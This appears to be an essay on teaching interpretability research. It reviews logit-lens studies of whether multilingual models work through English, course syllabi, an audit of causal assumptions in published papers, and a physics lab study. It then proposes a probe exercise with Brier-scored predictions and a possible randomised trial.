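Here x(L) is the residual stream at one position after layer L, and W is the output matrix. For the text "Miles Davis plays the", Northeastern's notes show the top word changing from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" to "trumpet".

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used this method on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word for "flower" had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last few layers.

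The course asks students to design experiments that separate the rival explanations of this pattern. The table gives one possible experiment for each.

| Explanation | Possible experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The output matrix favours English tokens whatever it receives | Apply it to random vectors and to activations from unrelated prompts | English words still come out on top |
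| The pattern is an artefact of how text splits into tokens | Use only words that are a single token in both languages | The English words disappear |
| The model works through English | Swap the part of the activation that reads as "flower" for the part that reads as "cloud" | The Chinese answer changes to "cloud", and control edits don't have this effect |

Wendler and colleagues' results already count against simple versions of the first two explanations. The middle layers gave the correct English translation, which a general preference for English tokens wouldn't produce. The researchers also chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents.

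A subtler version of the first explanation is harder to rule out. Suppose the activation represents the idea of a flower without belonging to any language. An output matrix trained mostly on English might still give "flower" a higher score than its Chinese equivalent. The logit lens measures only how well an activation matches the output matrix, so it can't show whether the activation or the matrix favors English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't think the model first translates into English. The course's reading list describes the paper less carefully, as "revealing that models often pivot through English", although the notes go on to question that reading.

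In a follow-up intervention study, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that steering worked better with directions computed from English text than with directions computed from the language in use. This fits the idea that the model decides in something close to English. But the English directions might also work better because a model trained mostly on English represents English text more reliably, which would make those directions less noisy. A student who cites this result can say that English-derived directions had more effect, and should treat "the model thinks in English" as one possible explanation.

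### Sessions on scepticism and graded critiques

The course gives scepticism less prominence than its plan suggests. Northeastern University's *Week 0* lists scepticism among the topics for weeks 9 to 11 and states that carefully validated negative results count as success. But the course schedule (Northeastern University, 2026) has no session with that title. It puts the pitfalls of probing in week 6 and a feedback day in week 10.

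The notes for Northeastern University's *Week 10* give the fullest advice. They tell students to repeat their analysis on a model with random weights, compare the components they found with random ones, predict the effect of an intervention before making it, and look for agreement between at least three independent methods. This is good advice, but the first and last checks are too easy to pass. The sample code for the random-weights check only requires the two interpretations to differ, and two sets of measurements almost always do. A student needs to know whether the trained model gives a clearly better result than random copies do. Agreement between three methods can also mislead, since Quirke's ablation, probe and restoration results all seemed to support the same label for a set of heads until a control patch contradicted it.

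Other courses rely on criticism of published papers. In *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a separate seminar at Northeastern University, students take turns as "Reviewer 2" and criticise the week's reading. Presentations, discussion and critiques make up 40% of the grade. One session covers both the BERT neuron study and the subspace illusion, and another includes the work on autoencoders trained on random transformers. Geva and Gottesman's Tel Aviv University course, *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), assigns the BERT study only as optional reading. UC Berkeley's reading group, *AI Interpretability* (2026), spends a week on causal scrubbing and discusses what each paper claims and how to evaluate those claims.

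Reviewing papers teaches students which mistakes to look for, but it's much easier to be sceptical of someone else's work. A student who has just got a clean plot the night before a project update has little reason to look for flaws in it. An exercise would have to require students to criticise their own results at that moment.

### Writing down the assumptions

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims should list the assumptions behind them. It distinguishes a validation metric, which measures what changed, from an identification assumption, which must hold for the change to support the claim. For example, if patching a head lowers the logit difference by 2, that drop is a validation metric. A student who concludes that the head normally supports the right answer is relying on identification assumptions, and one assumption is that the patch didn't activate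 a pathway that is usually inactive.

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary and John circuit. None had a section listing such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three did so with some caveats. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and one person did all the coding. The coder recorded that Wang and colleagues did not try to test whether their claims could be false, which seems harsh given that they tested for completeness.

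The second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders. Nineteen papers substituted a validation metric for an assumption by a strict rule, and 26 did by a looser one. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another coder repeated the work, agreement with the strict results was lower on both questions, at 0.25 and 0.08 respectively.

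Lin and Liu rely most on the finding that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen such a section in the main text. The result from the first ten papers is better evidence because the coder searched their text, though neither audit gives a reliable rate for the field.

Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on the rate. They ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, give a test or possible refutation for each, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. A student could do this on half a page. The entries below use invented results for an attention head on the Mary and John prompts.

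| What the student fills in | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim, and whether it is causal | Causal: this head affects the choice of name on these prompts |
| The experiment behind it | Replacing the head's output with its value on the altered prompt lowered the average logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5 on 200 prompts |
| What has to be true for the experiment to support the claim | (1) The replacement didn't disrupt the model in some unrelated way. (2) The lower logit difference reflects a weaker preference for the right name |
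| A check that could have failed | Replacing ten random heads one at a time never lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 |
| A result that would count against the claim | New names and sentence templates show no fall |
| What the student isn't claiming | That the head supplies a fixed share of the answer, or that it works alone |

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such statements could become boilerplate. Students could easily copy "the replacement didn't disrupt the model" from one exercise to the next. An instructor can reduce this by giving marks mainly for the check, and only if the check could have contradicted the statement.

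### What a physics course achieved

*Teaching critical thinking* (Holmes, Wieman and Bonn, 2015) describes a first-year physics lab in which about 130 students repeatedly compared one set of measurements with another, or with a model. They then had to decide what to do about the result, and usually took better measurements. The comparison group, about 130 students who had taken the course a year earlier, did the same experiments and learned many of the same methods of analysis, but the course didn't ask them to act on their comparisons.

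One of the tools for comparing two measurements was

t′ = (A − B) / √(δA² + δB²)

where A and B are the measurements and δA and δB are their uncertainties. The thresholds of 1 and 3 are the same as in Stein and colleagues' pendulum study, so a value between them is unclear.

An interpretability student can use the same calculation to compare a trained network with a random one. Suppose a probe is 82% accurate on the trained network and 79% accurate on a random copy, each with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. Then

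t′ = 3 / √(2² + 2²) ≈ 1.1

so the evidence is unclear. If the uncertainty comes only from the number of test examples, nine times as many examples would reduce each uncertainty to about 0.67. With the same gap of 3 points, t′ would rise to about 3.2. (This would show a difference from that one random copy. Others might score higher.)

The course gradually withdrew its instructions to make comparisons and act on them, and by weeks 16 and 17 both groups had identical instructions. More than half of the students taught with the new method still changed their experiments or proposed changes, about 12 times the rate in the comparison group. The ratio is large partly because almost nobody in the comparison group did either.

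The results from week 17 are more relevant to overclaiming. The textbook model for that week's circuit left out some resistance, so good data would contradict it. More than three quarters of the students taught with the new method noticed the disagreement, nearly four times the rate in the comparison group, and over half explained it correctly. About a third of all the students took another lab course the following year. In that course, 40% of those taught with the new method explained a similar flaw in a model, compared with 10% of the others.

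The improvement took time. In week 2, when the students timed a pendulum, few in either group noted that their data disagreed with the expected result. Many in the new course wanted to improve their measurements so that the data would agree with the model. A single lesson on overclaiming would probably have as little effect as the course had by week 2.

The study didn't assign students at random, and the main coder knew which group had produced each notebook. A second coder, who didn't know the groups, checked about a tenth of the work and largely agreed with the main coder. The two groups had nearly identical scores on a physics test at the start, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the result. But the new course also taught some extra tools for comparing data, so it's hard to tell how much each part contributed.

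These students aren't closely comparable to people learning interpretability. They had months of graded practice, and most planned to study science or engineering, while many ARENA learners work alone for a few weeks without grades. Still, the basic activity carries over well. A learner can compare a patch with a control patch, decide whether the difference is clear, and improve the experiment if it isn't.

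### Prediction, errors and confidence

In the rebuilt exercise below, students also predict results before observing them, diagnose mistakes, and get feedback on their confidence. The limited search found no trial of any of these methods with interpretability students, and Holmes and colleagues didn't test them separately, so the case for including them rests mostly on reasoning about how each should help.

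Writing down a prediction before an experiment makes it harder for learners to decide afterwards that any result fits the explanation they expected. In an experiment plan for Othello-GPT on BlueDot Impact's blog, the experimenter states the reason for each intervention, the exact change and the expected output before running it. The plan also uses probes made of random numbers for comparison. It illustrates the practice but doesn't test whether learners benefit.

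A little evidence on confidence comes from the randomised trial of *PatchLens*, in which participants rated how well they could explain nine ideas about language models. *PatchLens* users gave themselves an average of 3.45 out of 5 and answered 57% of the knowledge questions correctly. Users of the other tool gave themselves 3.30 and got 67% right. Neither difference was statistically clear. Within each group, people who knew more tended to rate themselves higher, but the study couldn't establish whether they could tell which ideas they understood. Fifteen of the 61 participants gave all nine ideas the same rating.

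General ratings of this kind aren't much use for teaching calibration, because a student who answers "4 out of 5" never finds out whether that was right. A probability attached to a specific claim is more useful, as long as someone can later establish whether the claim was true.

### A rebuilt probe exercise

Nobody has tested the following proposed exercise on students. It uses a small model whose mechanism the instructor already knows. The model reads three names, such as "Mary John John". The first two names are different, and the third, the giver's name, repeats one of them. The correct answer is the other name, here "Mary". The student has to find out whether the model uses the order of the first two names, meaning whether the giver's name comes first or second.

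There are two versions of the model, with two layers each. In both, a head in the first layer works out the order and writes it into the residual stream at the last position. The versions differ only in the second layer:

- Version A reads the order and copies the name from the other position.
- Version B ignores the order and copies whichever name differs from the giver's.

Both versions always give the right answer. They also have identical activations after the first layer, so no probe at that point can tell them apart, however accurate it is.

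Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, can produce such models. The instructor may have to add the unused head in version B by hand, because a compiler normally leaves out steps that don't affect the output. Each version goes to a randomly chosen half of the class. Students know the two possible mechanisms and the even split, but not which version they have.

1. Before running anything, the student predicts the probe's accuracy and what will happen to the answer if an edit reverses the order. They also write down the probability that their model uses the order, which should be about 50%.
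2. They train a linear probe for the order on activations after the first layer, and test it on names that it hasn't seen. Suppose the accuracy is 100%. They state the probability again.
3. They repeat the probe on 20 copies of the model with random weights. Suppose these score between 45 and 57%. The student can now claim that the order is linearly decodable because of how the first layer works, and that a random network wouldn't make it so easy to read.
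4. They set the part of the activation that carries the order to its average value and train a new probe. If the new probe does no better than guessing, the edit hasn't left behind another copy that a linear probe can read. They then reverse the order information and record the answers. As a control, they make an edit of the same size in several random directions.
5. They list at least two other explanations for what they found, with a result that would count against each one. For example, the edit might have damaged the model, in which case many answers should be neither of the two names in the input.
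6. They write the strongest claim that the evidence supports.
7. They give a final probability that the model uses the order, and the instructor reveals the version.

In version A, reversing the order information changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". The student could write, "The model uses the order of the names on these inputs. Reversing it after the first layer changed all 200 answers to the other name, while edits in random directions changed none." In version B, the answer stays the same, and the student could write, "The order is decodable after the first layer, but the model doesn't use it there on these inputs. Removing or reversing it changed no answers."

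In version B, "the model doesn't represent the order" would be an overclaim, because the probe decoded the order perfectly. But "the order may or may not matter" would be an underclaim, because the student has done a clean intervention and can report the result.

The companion page *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes* already advises learners to ask what claim each figure is meant to establish. The rebuilt exercise makes them write the answer down before the next result changes what they remember thinking.

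### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score for one claim is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For the claim that the model uses the order, the possible scores include these:

| Stated probability | Version A, where the claim is true | Version B, where it is false | Average over the class |
|---|---|---|---|
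| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.4525 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A student who sees the perfect probe result in step 2 and puts the probability at 95% will score very well in version A and very badly in version B. No answer can do better on average than 50% at that stage, because the probe gives the same result in both versions. After the intervention, a confident answer is justified, and a student with version B who then answers 5% scores 0.0025.

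The score rewards honesty. If a claim has a true chance q of being right, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the student's answer, so the best strategy is to set p equal to q. If 80% of a student's claims are true, saying 80% each time gives an average score of 0.16. Saying 95% gives 0.1825, and saying 60% gives 0.20.

Students could still get good scores by making only trivial claims, such as "the model has two layers". The instructor should therefore choose the claims that students assign probabilities to, and grade the written conclusion separately.

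A single score is also very weak evidence about a student. Suppose a student gives ten claims a probability of 90% and seven turn out to be true. A perfectly calibrated student would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. If 28 out of 40 such claims were true, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation, provided the claims were independent, but claims about the same model usually aren't. The scores are more useful when an instructor combines them over many exercises, or over a whole class to see where most students went wrong.

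Models with known mechanisms are also much tidier than ordinary language models. A compiled model keeps each piece of information in its own direction, so an edit can change the order and nothing else. InterpBench is a more realistic collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits, including one for a version of the Mary and John task, but their other components are trained not to affect the answer. Someone who is well calibrated on these models could still be badly overconfident about GPT-2.

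For an ordinary model, the instructor can score students' predictions about measurements. Before removing a head from GPT-2 small, students could estimate the probability that the average logit difference will fall by at least 1 on 200 new prompts. The experiment settles whether it does, even though nobody knows the complete mechanism. This exercise gives students practice on real models, but it can't show whether they have correctly explained why the difference fell.

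### Doubt without underclaiming

A course that only penalises strong claims will teach students to make weak ones. A student who answers 50% every time gets a penalty of 0.25 on every claim, and so avoids large penalties. After the intervention in version B, that student would fall behind classmates who said 5%, because their penalty would be only 0.0025. Written conclusions need similar grading, so a student who writes "this head may be involved" should lose marks if they have good evidence that removing the head changes the answer.

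Students also need a way to act on their doubts. The first PatchLens workshop left some philosophy students less confident, so the developers designed the final tool to explain what the technique does and doesn't show alongside each result. A separate page of warnings is easy to skip. In a notebook, the question "What else could explain this?" should go directly under the plot, with space for an answer and a cell to test it.

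Fairly little of the extra work is computing time. Training a linear probe on a small model takes seconds, so even 20 random copies are manageable. Writing predictions, rival explanations and a careful conclusion might add an hour. An ARENA set that takes a day or two has room for that, but doing it for every technique could mean covering fewer techniques. It would make more sense to leave the first exercise on each method as a clean demonstration and use the longer format once the learner can run the method.

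Following Holmes and colleagues, instructors should then gradually reduce the instructions. The first exercise could supply the random model and the control edit, a later one could ask students to choose their own, and the last could ask only for a conclusion. At least one exercise should supply data that contradict the published result, so that agreeing with the paper isn't always the right answer.

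### Testing the proposal

A trial could randomly assign learners to the rebuilt exercise or to an ordinary notebook on the same method, with equal time for each. Both groups would then analyse a new model with a known mechanism and write a conclusion without prompts. Coders who didn't know which group each learner was in would count both overclaims and underclaims, because a course could reduce overclaims just by making everyone's conclusions vague.

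Heim, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *What influences students’ abilities to critically evaluate scientific investigations?*, used standard physics and biology tests that describe an experiment and ask students to judge its design and data. An interpretability version could show every student the same probe, patch and control results, then ask which conclusions those results support and what to do next. This would be quicker to mark than free writing, but students may recognise an overclaim on a list and still write one themselves.

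The trial would need more people than most interpretability courses enrol. Suppose 50% of learners overclaim after an ordinary notebook and 30% do after the rebuilt exercise. The trial would need about 93 learners in each group to detect that difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold. PatchLens, with 61 participants, could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.2 questions out of 13. Several courses would probably have to combine their students, or a free online curriculum could assign the two versions at random.

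Northeastern invited the students in its 2026 course to join an optional study of what they learned, but the limited search found no published results. Until someone runs a trial, an instructor who uses the rebuilt exercise can say that it is based on sensible principles and a promising physics course, but not that it reduces overclaiming.
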